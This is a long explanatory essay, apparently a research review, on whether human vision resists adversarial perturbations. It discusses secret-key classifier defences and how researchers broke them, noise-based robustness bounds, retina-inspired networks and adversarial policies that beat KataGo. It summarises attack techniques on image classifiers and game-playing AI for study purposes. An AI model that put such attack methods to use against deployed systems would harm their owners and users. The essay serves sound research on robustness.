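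Sealed hardware can also leak information through its power use. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tested a defence that disguised this signal by a fixed public rule. The accuracy of one attacking model rose from 45.5% to 56.5% once attackers retrained it on disguised signals. The paper therefore classed a fixed public rule as obfuscation and suggested drawing a fresh secret pattern for each use. Recordings from a few neurons are a comparable leak from the brain. Yuan and colleagues used signals from 22 neurons to improve their attack without mapping any connections.

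Limited access still matters for practical security. Someone who wonders whether advertisers could fool them this year can reasonably assume that no advertiser has direct access to their brain. But claims that human vision is robust are usually about how far ordinary pictures are from the nearest picture that would cause an error, and limiting access to the brain does not change that distance.

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, make a similar distinction between making a classifier insensitive to small perturbations and making harmful perturbations computationally hard to find. They cite a theoretical argument that the second approach is sound because cryptography also relies on problems that take too much computation to solve. Even if the brain's wiring were a legitimate secret, its secrecy would support only the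 claim that errors in human vision are hard to find.

### Machine defences with a real key

Several machine-learning defences do have a secret that their designers can replace. Taran and colleagues published their algorithm and hid only a key, which determined how the system shuffled a picture's pixels before classifying it. The attacker could see the classifier's answers but not the shuffled picture, because seeing it would have made the key easy to discover. The defence therefore relied on protected servers or chips as well as on the key.

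Shuffling a whole picture destroys much of the information that a network needs. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) found that a network using this method correctly classified only 65% of ordinary pictures on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. They scrambled the values within small blocks instead. Their best-known result was 91.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a gradient attack with an L-infinity budget of 8 levels, compared with 46.44% for a form of adversarial training.

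AprilPyone and Kiya explicitly applied Carlini and colleagues' two conditions. The owner could replace the key by retraining the network, and the researchers believed nobody could extract it from the network or its training data. However, their threat model assumed that the attacker never sees answers computed with the correct key, so it left out the ordinary queries that the non-extractability condition is about. Nobody can protect a person this way, because anyone can show them a picture and ask what they see.

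In one of their own experiments, a simulated attacker also overcame most of the key's protection. In this version of the defence, the key determined which half of the 48 values in each block to invert, giving about 32 trillion possible keys. The attacker knew the network's weights, started with a random guess and repeatedly swapped two of its values, keeping the swaps that made the network more accurate. After about 11,000 tests, the attacker had a key with which 78% of attacks succeeded. A nearly correct key worked nearly as well as the real one, so the attacker could improve the guess step by step. Researchers can improve a model of human vision in the same way.

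Their block-shuffling method withstood this search, with an attack success rate of only 3.7%, but Rusu and colleagues later broke it without looking for the key. They kept the defended network's published weights and trained a new first stage that let the network recognise ordinary pictures. They then computed gradients through both and used them to make pictures that reduced the accuracy of the real, keyed system to 0%.

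Rusu and colleagues' own defence uses a 64-bit key. For each picture, it trains a small network to reproduce the colour at every position, and passes that network's internal activity to the classifier. The key fixes the network's starting values and the order of training. On ordinary pictures, the classifier averaged about 30% accuracy across 100,000 wrong keys, compared with 93% for the right key. The researchers then attacked the defence without the key, changing each value by up to 8 levels.

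| Attack on the keyed defence | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Pictures designed on an ordinary network | 82% |
| Pictures designed on an adversarially trained network | 39% |
| Pictures designed with the new first stage | 35% |

These results resemble those for people, in that attacks designed on an ordinary network did little, while attacks designed on an adversarially trained one did much more. Here we know that the defence had many errors within the budget that the ordinary attack had missed. A hidden system can therefore resist ordinary transfer attacks without being robust, though this does not prove that people have such errors at small budgets. Rusu and colleagues did not claim that their defended classifier was robust.

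Later designs have their own restrictions. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) reports that earlier keyed models resisted white-box attackers who lacked the key but remained vulnerable to query-based attacks, which do not require the key. It proposes choosing among several keyed models at random. *SPRINT* (2025), a keyed method for identifying which program generated an image, assumes that attackers know the method but cannot query the detector. It treats an attack that uses the detector's true key as a compromise of the secret.

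The newest defences differ in how much security their keys are said to provide. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses a key to reorder and rescale a network's internal channels, which protects the network against tampering. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but the paper claims only that the key makes an attack harder, not that it provides cryptographic secrecy.

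*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses secret bits to round pixel values to nearby prime numbers. For example, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, and its secret bit determines whether the system rounds this down to 37 or up to 41. The detector looks for altered pictures by comparing the rounded version with a network's ordinary view of the picture. It was between 84% and 90% accurate against attackers who knew everything except the bits, and more than 95% accurate against most attacks that ignored the defence.

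All these secrets differ from the brain's wiring in ways that matter for testing. The designers chose the key separately from the ability to recognise objects, so they can publish almost everything else and still change the key. They can also give the key to a friendly attacker and measure how much protection it had provided. Nobody can run that test on a person, because the ability to see and the supposed secret lie in the same connections.

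### If the secret leaks

Better models of vision gradually reveal how people can be influenced, and people cannot respond by changing their brains. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both Elsayed and colleagues' and Veerabadran and colleagues' studies, said in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023) that the targeted manipulation of people was one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He imagined a system that used his online history to generate video, audio and text tailored to his brain, and said that he "wouldn't stand a chance" against it.

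The effects he reported were much smaller, biasing people's choices by only about 2 to 3% at the smallest budget. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, add that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Even a weak influence could be a concern if people do not notice it. If a two-point bias carried over to a decision on which a million people were evenly split, it would change about 20,000 choices. But participants in these experiments chose between two almost identical pictures, with nothing at stake, so the results give no reason to expect the same bias in a purchase or a vote.

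Small perturbations are also only indirect evidence for Sohl-Dickstein's fear, because a manipulator who can generate an entire video doesn't need to limit themselves to small changes to an existing image. Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, in which a program used rewards to steer people's choices, is closer to what he described. A leak may be dangerous mainly because it lets someone predict how a particular person will respond. Wei and colleagues improved their predictions with about 500 answers per person. An online service can record many more responses, although clicks may be less informative than answers in a controlled experiment.

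People can't replace their wiring, so they have to rely on outside protection, such as limits on the data that services collect about their responses. Asking someone else to look at a suspicious picture would help against an attack that exploits weaknesses specific to one person. It would help much less against pictures like those of Gaziv and colleagues, which were not designed for a particular viewer and would often mislead the second person too.

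## Is there evidence of human robustness that does not depend on the attacker?

Failed attacks on people are only weak evidence that human vision is robust. An argument from geometry or from how the eye and brain work could be stronger, because it would cover every perturbation of a given kind, including those nobody has tried. The argument from object shape is an incomplete attempt at such an argument.

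### Patterns too fine for the eye

The optics of the eye provide a small but real example. In 2020, Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, put the limit of these optics at about 60 cycles per degree of the visual field, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark one. The eye blurs away anything finer. If B stands for this blurring, x for a picture and δ for a perturbation that contains only finer patterns, then

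B(x + δ) = B(x) + B(δ) = B(x)

The retina receives the same image with and without the perturbation, so the brain cannot respond to the perturbation, however the brain is wired and whatever the attacker knows. This argument is stronger evidence of robustness to such patterns than a million failed attacks would be.

The guarantee rarely matters in practice. A picture 224 pixels wide can show at most 112 pairs of light and dark stripes from side to side. The eye blocks even the finest of these only when the picture spans less than about 1.9 degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. At ordinary viewing distances, an attacker can therefore use almost any pattern the picture can hold.

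### Counting errors in noise

Geometry also limits how robust a classifier can be. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) explored this idea on a simple artificial dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applied it to photographs with added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s.

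Suppose a fixed classifier gets a fraction p of the noisy copies of a photograph wrong, where p is less than one half. Then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse normal function, is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area below it. For p = 0.01 this point is about −2.33, so with s = 0.1 the median distance to an error is at most 0.23 in L2. For a picture with 150,528 values, the noise has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39. So for at least half the noisy copies, a further change about 1/170 as long as the noise is enough to cause an error.

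The simplest case is a flat boundary with all the errors on its far side. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a picture across it, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. An error rate of 1% therefore puts the boundary 2.33s from the original photograph, however many pixels it has. Ford and colleagues then used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which shows that an error region with a flat boundary is further from a typical noisy copy than any other region containing the same share of the copies.

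An experimenter can show that these errors exist by counting mistakes on random noise, without searching for them. But like a successful attack, this count gives only an upper bound on robustness.

The proof covers noisy pictures. For the original photograph, the formula gives the exact distance only if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues therefore used a gradient attack on several networks to search for errors around ordinary pictures. Most of the errors they found were at about the distance that a flat boundary would give. In one example with s = 0.08, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest image classified as a poodle 0.246 from the photograph, and the attack found one at 0.189. It also found an image with a different wrong classification at only 0.024.

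Error rates on noisy pictures can also expose gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several defences known to rely on it, including the one that randomly resized pictures, and none improved accuracy on noisy pictures. The check is imperfect, since one network for handwritten digits became more robust to small perturbations without improving in noise.

People do well on this kind of check. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found that moderate noise lowered human accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1%, and lowered the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network, from 89.9% to 44.0%. This is good evidence that people cope better with noise than the network does, but very little evidence about how far away their nearest errors are. With a flat boundary and s = 0.1, even an error rate of one in a million corresponds to a distance of only 0.48. The longest perturbation that the crocodile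 conjecture allows is about 3.9 long. If a viewer's nearest error were that far away, behind a flat boundary, fewer than one noisy picture in 10³⁰⁰ would reveal it.

### Do people have a fixed set of errors?

Ford and colleagues stated their result for machine-learning models, but Veerabadran and colleagues took it to cover "any classifier, human or machine". They reasoned that because people sometimes misclassify pictures, human adversarial examples may also be inevitable, though not necessarily the same ones that fool networks.

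The proof assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, but people do not. Suppose a viewer presses the wrong button on 1% of trials, whatever the picture shows. Putting p = 0.01 into the formula gives a distance of 0.23, but there is no picture at any distance that this viewer usually gets wrong. If we count the brain's momentary state as part of the classifier, the answers are fixed for each state and the bound applies. However, the nearest error may move whenever the state changes, so a perturbation that works now might fail a second later.

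Raw human error rates are the wrong numbers to put into the formula. In the 2017 experiment, people made errors on 19.5% of the pictures without noise and on 24.9% with it, so noise did not cause most of the errors. The bound also requires an error rate for noisy copies of one photograph that the viewer can normally name, which an average over many photographs does not provide.

Some human errors in noise do seem to come from the picture and not from slips. Geirhos and Meding (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

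error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who are each right 80% of the time would agree in this sense on 68% of pictures by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 80%, their error consistency is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) reports an average of 0.361 between people of different age groups on distorted pictures, and agreement rose as the noise got stronger. Purely random slips would not produce this much agreement. But some photographs may be harder than others in any noise, even if people don't reliably get particular noisy copies wrong. To apply the bound, an experimenter would have to show each person exactly the same noisy pictures several times and count the errors that recur.

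Even recurring errors on noisy copies would not show that ordinary photographs are close to an error. Imagine an observer who names a photograph correctly until the total change exceeds 38.96, and always incorrectly after that. With s = 0.1, the length of the noise averages 38.80 and varies by only about 0.07, so about 1% of the noisy copies cross the limit. A typical noisy copy is then just 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the bound, but the clean photograph is almost 39 away. No real viewer works like this, but the example shows that the theorem alone does not imply that people have adversarial examples close to clear photographs. The word "may" in Veerabadran and colleagues' claim is therefore necessary. Ford and colleagues found a match for clean pictures in the networks they tested, but it might not hold for brains.

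### What could noise prove about a person?

Noise can also be used to prove that a system is robust, but the proof applies to a vote. The evaluator adds noise to a picture many times, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If a fraction q of all possible noisy copies receive that answer, and q is more than one half, no perturbation shorter than

s × Φ⁻¹(q)

can change the result of the vote. The attacker's knowledge makes no difference. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, used this method with 100,000 noisy copies per picture to check the robustness of their networks.

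An experimenter could in principle do the same with a person. The person's answers could vary, as long as earlier pictures did not influence later answers. Judging 100,000 copies of each photograph at one answer a second would take about 28 hours, and the guaranteed distance cannot exceed about 4s with that many copies. People still recognise objects under noise of length 30, which corresponds to an s of about 0.077 and a guarantee of up to about 0.31. If the viewer pressed the wrong button 1% of the time, the guarantee would fall to 0.18.

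These distances are far smaller than the perturbations of length 9 to 30 that Gaziv and colleagues used to change people's reports. The guarantee would also cover only the vote over noisy copies, not the viewer's answer to the clean photograph. So even a very ambitious experiment of this kind could not confirm the crocodile conjecture.

### How large is the set of pictures that count as a cat?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) makes a different geometric argument, based on the set of all pictures that a system assigns to a concept, which it calls a perceptual manifold. A network's manifold for "cat" contains every possible picture that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. If this manifold extends in almost every direction, a picture of anything else is likely to lie close to it, and a small perturbation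 can make the network label that picture "cat".

To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the network's gradient until its confidence passed the threshold. They measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions of variation:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

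Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a dimension of 3, while variances of 100, 1 and 1 give about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be almost equal in a high-dimensional set. This measure underestimates the dimension unless there are enormous numbers of samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treated its results for networks as lower bounds.

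A standard network's sets for the ten CIFAR-10 categories had participation ratios of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs from the same categories. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave similar results, even when the text was a meaningless string of letters.

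The researchers also gave a simple model of why dimension should matter. They treated a concept as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, where each pixel value is between 0 and 1. Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance from a random picture, for a total of (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

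Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random pictures. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional sets of the most robust networks were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer.

Part of the correlation with robustness may come from the sampling method. The search stops as soon as the network is confident. If a slight change is enough to make a fragile network classify random noise as a cat, the samples will keep nearly all the variation of the starting noise, and their dimension will be close to the maximum. A short distance to the set can therefore cause a high measured dimension as well as result from one. The network results also depend on attacks, because the robustness figures come from AutoAttack and the distances come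 from a gradient search that may miss closer pictures.

The estimate for humans is mostly an assumption. Salvatore and colleagues tested no participants, and used the dimension of ordinary photographs as a stand-in for the dimension of all the pictures that people would confidently call a cat. But people still recognise a cat when a little noise is added to a photograph in any direction, so the human set also extends at least slightly in every direction. Including pictures with faint noise would hardly change the participation ratio, which depends mainly on large differences between pictures, but it would affect the comparison of nearest neighbours much more. Including pictures of a clear cat surrounded by strong noise, which people would also recognise, would raise the participation ratio.

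The standard network classified 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. If the researchers had measured its concepts by the photographs it recognised, as they did for people, they would have found a dimension close to the human figure. The enormous gap appears only because they searched for strange pictures that the network accepts but not for ones that people accept. Nobody could run the same search on a person, because it needs gradients. The samples do show that networks confidently label many pictures that look like noise to people. This supports the narrow claim that people resist patterns designed for networks, but it does not show that human concepts contain no strange pictures of their own.

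### A network with a retina

Other researchers have looked for the source of human robustness in known features of the visual system. Two of these are that the retina samples more densely at the centre of gaze and that cells in the visual cortex respond to image patches of different sizes. Vuyyuru and colleagues added each feature to a standard network to see whether the network became more robust.

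Their retinal model resampled the picture densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere. Their cortical model cut out four squares around a point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, and resized each to 40 by 40 pixels. Both models averaged their scores over five points in the picture. The researchers compared both models with a plain network and with one that averaged over five ordinary crops, so that averaging over several parts of the picture could not by itself explain an improvement.

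At L-infinity budgets up to 0.02, the retinal and cortical features usually improved accuracy under attack, by up to about 30 percentage points, but they made no significant difference at larger budgets. The retinal model lost almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures and was 1.62 points better than the best comparison network on ImageNet, while the cortical model was about 5 points worse. Adversarial training gave more protection than either. Shrinking and enlarging pictures evenly reduced robustness, so the retinal model's benefit seems to come from its uneven sampling.

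They took gradient masking seriously. They computed gradients through the whole of each model, including the new sampling stages, and ran several of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend:

- With a budget of half the brightness range, the attack reduced every model's accuracy to 0%.
- Attacks with several steps always did at least as well as attacks with one.
- White-box attacks did much better than pictures designed on a standard network.
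- Running the attack for up to 1,000 steps reduced accuracy only slightly further.

These results make it unlikely that masking explains the whole gain, but they still depend on the attacks used. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tests another defence that combines several resolutions of a picture, this one with added noise. The defence had withstood several strong attacks, but adaptive attacks cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

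The retinal model's advantage also shrank in a later test. Shah and Raj rebuilt it, used a stronger white-box attack, and tested it on all 1,000 ImageNet categories instead of the ten visually distinct ones in most of the original experiments. It kept 2.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary network and 43.5% for an adversarially trained one. Uneven sampling therefore contributed very little under these conditions, but this does not prove that the original measurements were wrong, because the networks and the choice of viewing points also differed. Shah and Raj's own model, which blurred the picture and faded its colours away from the viewing point, kept 17.2%. The largest part of its robustness came from adding noise during training.

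### From the network to the brain

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Vuyyuru and colleagues concluded that uneven sampling and a range of patch sizes may partly explain why primates withstand small perturbations, and that something like an anomaly detector may handle large ones. They guessed that people start to notice the perturbations at about the budget where the two features stop helping, or somewhat above it. However, the paper's appendix describes an informal inspection of one photograph of a shark in which the changes became visible only at a budget of about 0.2 or 0.5, at least ten times the highest budget at which the features helped.

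The explanation also assumes that primates are robust, which is what it would need to prove. If we already knew that they were, a feature that makes networks more robust would be a good candidate for the cause, but it cannot establish that primates are robust. Shah and Raj make this assumption openly when they call biological perception, "perhaps axiomatically", one of the most robust perceptual systems in existence.

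The brain does a great deal of processing after the retina, and those later stages might be fragile in ways that a network's are not. The networks with retinal sampling still made many errors at moderate budgets, so retinal sampling is not enough to make a system robust. If people are robust at those budgets, something else must be responsible. A feature protects the brain regardless of later processing only if it removes a perturbation completely, as the optics of the eye remove very fine stripes.

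Two systems can both be robust without seeing alike. Reznik and colleagues used an image-generating network to make 1,008 pictures, each of which a pair of adversarially trained networks confidently put in different categories. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. On the pictures made using it, each network predicted people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because whenever one of a pair agreed with a person, the other disagreed. Seventeen other robust networks, which had played no part in making the pictures, provide a more informative comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Training can evidently make a network more robust without making it categorize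 pictures as people do, so its robustness is poor evidence of how people would respond.

Vuyyuru and colleagues acknowledged that their approach could count against the claim of robustness, because weaknesses in increasingly accurate models of primate vision might mean that attacks on people were possible. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, did something similar for the fruit fly, whose visual wiring biologists have mapped. Their model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections taken from the map, and they trained only 734 free parameters. They added a decoder that uses the activity of the model's motion-detecting cells to predict whether an approaching object will hit the fly.

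The researchers could compute gradients through all of this, so they ran a white-box attack that changed the object's texture. The model's accuracy held up well under flicker and other ordinary disturbances but collapsed under the attack. Versions with the same kinds of cell but without the detailed wiring were more robust in almost every test. In this case, copying the biological wiring more closely made the model more efficient to run but not more robust.

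The researchers traced the failure to how the model detects motion. A simple motion detector multiplies the contrast at one point a moment ago by the contrast at a neighbouring point now. If a bright patch moves outwards from the first point to the second, both contrasts are +1 and the product is +1, which signals outward motion. If the patch turns dark on the way, the product is −1, which signals inward motion. This reversal is the basis of an illusion called reverse-phi, which affects flies, macaques and people. The adversarial textures reversed the same signal. The researchers also designed textures only to reverse this signal, without using the model, and these made the model fail too.

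This is stronger evidence than a transfer attack, successful or not, because it identifies a computation that real flies are known to use and shows how to exploit it. But the decoder was artificial, training filled in what the wiring map left out, and the attack was on the model, not on an insect. The next step would be to show the textures to real flies and see whether they fail to dodge.

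## How far should claims of human robustness be discounted?

No proof covers human vision beyond the finest patterns, which the eye blurs away. The case for human robustness therefore rests largely on the argument from shape and on attacks that failed. According to the discounting argument, the failed attacks are worthless as evidence because the attackers knew too little about the brain:

1. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attacker was well informed about the target.
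2. Everyone who has attacked human vision has been poorly informed about it.
3. Therefore, the failure of their attacks is not evidence that human vision is robust.

Members of an online forum were already discussing this idea in 2015. One asked whether someone who knew everything about a person's visual processing could use an almost random picture to convince that person they were seeing a lion. Another replied that nobody could do that to a human visual cortex, and a third suggested starting with a simulated mouse.

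### Are the premises true?

The premise about attackers is largely true, although some knew more than others. Elsayed and colleagues had to rely on transfer from ordinary networks, while later attackers with better surrogates often succeeded when allowed large changes. The failed attacks that still support human robustness were mostly designed on ordinary networks or limited to very small changes.

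The premise that only attacks by well-informed attackers count as evidence is too strict. Carlini and colleagues called tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but "of very limited utility", which implies that they have some value. Their standard suits machine-learning defences because the inventors can always run an informed attack, and reviewers can withhold belief until they do. Nobody can yet run such an attack on a person, so we have to decide how much weight to give weaker evidence.

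In the paper that contains the crocodile conjecture, Wichmann and Geirhos argue that a network's failure to learn a task shows only that one network failed with its particular data and training, unless someone can prove that no network could succeed. Their reasoning also applies to attacks on people. Failed attacks tell us about other possible attacks only if we know how good the failed ones were.

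### What a failed attack is worth

Suppose an attack would succeed on a fragile system with probability q and would never succeed on a robust one. If the system is robust, the attack is certain to fail. If the system is fragile, the attack fails with probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a failure changes the odds of robustness as follows:

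odds after the failure = odds before × 1 / (1 − q)

The odds are the probability that the system is robust divided by the probability that it is fragile. The table gives the probability of robustness after one failed attack, for three starting points.

| q | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 10.5% | 51% | 90.5% |
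| 0.5 | 2 | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 53% | 91% | 99% |

The discounting argument's conclusion is correct only if q is zero, though it is nearly correct when q is 0.05 and badly wrong when q is 0.9. Even if q is zero, the argument gives no reason to think people are fragile. Someone who starts out 90% confident that people are robust, because the argument from shape seems convincing, can discard every failed attack as evidence and still be 90% confident.

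The value of q also depends on how common errors would be in a fragile system. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of finding an error near a picture that has one, and an experimenter tries it on 100 pictures without success. If a fragile system would have an error near every picture, the chance of 100 failures is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For the whole experiment, q is about 0.994, and a 50% probability that the system is robust rises to 99%. If only one picture in 100 would have a nearby error, the chance of 100 failures is about 95%, and the 50% probability rises to just 51%. The experiment would therefore be strong evidence against errors near every picture, but it would barely reduce the probability of rare ones.

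This calculation treats the 100 attempts as independent, but they may all fail for the same reason. If there is a 50% chance that the surrogate is too unlike a brain for the attack ever to work, q cannot exceed 0.5. Even a million failed attempts would then not raise a 50% prior above 67%.

### A thousand lost games of Go

Computer Go shows how misleading repeated failures to find a weakness can be. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, appeared in 2019 and plays far better than any person. Many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to end the game too early.

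The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search ahead, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched far enough to be much stronger than the best human players. The patched program already had this weakness when it won its 1,000 games. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

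They did this without KataGo's parameters. They needed only an unchanging copy of the program that they could run on any position as often as they liked. They also tried the adversary on two other strong programs without retraining it, and it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. If we take 6.1% as q, one loss by the adversary to Leela Zero would raise the probability that Leela Zero is robust from 50% to only 52%. But Leela Zero had the same weakness. An expert player on the team learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and beat Leela Zero without a computer's help.

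KataGo's developer then trained the program on positions from the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that it no longer lost to the original adversary. But when they trained that adversary further against the improved program, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, with only a slight change in strategy. They also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version, still beat it in 81% of games.

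This history supports heavily discounting claims that human vision is robust. The Go attacks worked because the attackers could play an unchanging opponent over and over, and attackers of people cannot do that. One contributor to *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagined a program that played the same Go professional millions of times and travelled back in time after every game. Such a program might find a blind spot that the professional had never noticed. A real professional remembers each defeat and cannot be returned to an earlier state for another game.

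Go differs from vision in that an exploit unfolds over many moves and has no perturbation budget. People also handled KataGo's difficult positions easily, and even amateurs beat the adversaries. A strong amateur in the forum discussion thought that no player beyond the beginner stage would be confused in the same way. But the adversaries had trained against KataGo, so their losses to amateurs are failed transfer attacks, which are weak evidence that the amateurs have no exploitable blind spots of their own.

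### Estimating q for attacks on people

Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that would never work on anything. They advise testing a new attack on models that are known to be insecure or were deliberately made insecure. The success rate on such models is also an estimate of q. For attacks on people, the best test would use a fragile system whose errors the evaluator can find but whose parameters are hidden from the attacker.

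Among stand-ins for the brain, ordinary networks are the easiest to fool, so they provide the strongest argument for a light discount. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one standard untargeted attack transferred between networks 75% to 92% of the time, depending on the network under attack. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found average black-box success rates of 75.5% to 79.0% for convolutional networks and 91.4% to 92.8% for the newer vision transformers. If a fragile brain were as easy to fool as another network, q would be roughly 0.75 to 0.93. One failed attack would then raise the probability of robustness from 50% to between 80% and 93%.

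People do withstand many of these perturbations. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that no type of adversarial noise it tested affected how people categorised pictures. But the noise was still detectable in brain scans. Activity for pictures from white-box attacks significantly resembled the network's internal response, while activity for unaltered pictures and pictures with random noise did not.

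The estimate of q falls sharply when the claim concerns a particular wrong answer and small changes to the picture. In 2016, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found that networks rarely gave the attacker's chosen label to pictures designed on other networks, even when the changes were larger. Methods have since improved, and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) succeeded 49.7% of the time on average with changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. With one surrogate, its technique raised the success rate of a basic attack from 0.2% to 10.2%. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that most targeted attacks still almost never transfer with changes of up to 4 levels.

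The crocodile conjecture is about a targeted attack with an even smaller budget of 2.55 levels. A perturbation transferred from one network would probably fail to make even another fragile network classify bananas as a crocodile. We would therefore learn almost nothing if it failed on a person, and the conjecture would have to rely on the argument from shape. Budget mattered less in the medical tests, where success rates hardly changed between 2 and 32 levels. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also warns that untargeted attacks with large budgets can succeed just by spoiling the picture, which would make their transfer rates a misleading guide to q.

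Networks are doubtful stand-ins for brains, but we can avoid this problem at perturbation budgets where researchers have already found human errors. At a perturbation length of 30, attacks designed on an ordinary network did not produce the errors that Gaziv and colleagues found with their best surrogate. If we count the answers people gave under the surrogate's perturbations as errors, the ordinary attack's q for people was close to zero.

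This is the most direct estimate available, and it undermines the argument for a small discount. If an attack missed people's errors at a large budget, there is no obvious reason to expect it to be good at finding them at a small one. The failure of ordinary transfer attacks is therefore very weak evidence of human robustness, even though such attacks work well between networks.

When a better attack fails to fool people, the failure is stronger evidence that they are robust, but nobody knows how much stronger. Researchers cannot measure q on people at small budgets without first knowing that people make errors at those budgets. They could instead use a detailed model of the visual system as a stand-in for a person, hide its parameters from the attackers, and compare the errors the attackers find with those that a white-box attack reveals. How well the result applied to people would still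 depend on how closely the model resembled a brain.

### Camouflage, magic and illusion

Human vision has faced adversaries for far longer than artificial networks have. Predators and prey hide from each other, armies disguise their equipment, and magicians deceive audiences for a living. One participant in the forum discussion argued that people have plenty of incentives to find tricks that work on other people, yet knew of no magician who could win at Go by confusing the opponent's senses with a strange sequence of moves, and of no army that used stage magic as a weapon. If easy, reliable exploits existed, surely someone would have found them by now.

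Others in the discussion replied that people do exploit each other, naming con artists, cult recruiters and hypnotists. They also pointed out that magicians can teach their tricks, which answers the worry that an exploit for human minds would be too strange for another person to learn. More fundamentally, nobody has run a systematic search for exploits against a human mind, as researchers did against KataGo. The participant who raised the point about incentives accepted that this might be why no such exploits had turned up.

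Borji uses a drawing that shows both a young woman and an old one to illustrate how much skill an illusion takes. The artist had to place the old woman's eyebrow without distorting the young woman's ear. But the artist had no gradient to follow, and a network's errors would also be hard to find by hand.

Borji also observes that different illusions affect different functions of the brain, such as processing motion or grouping shapes, and that current networks have fewer such functions. He suggests that more complicated models might allow more kinds of adversarial example. If so, the brain's complexity could be a source of undiscovered weaknesses as well as robustness.

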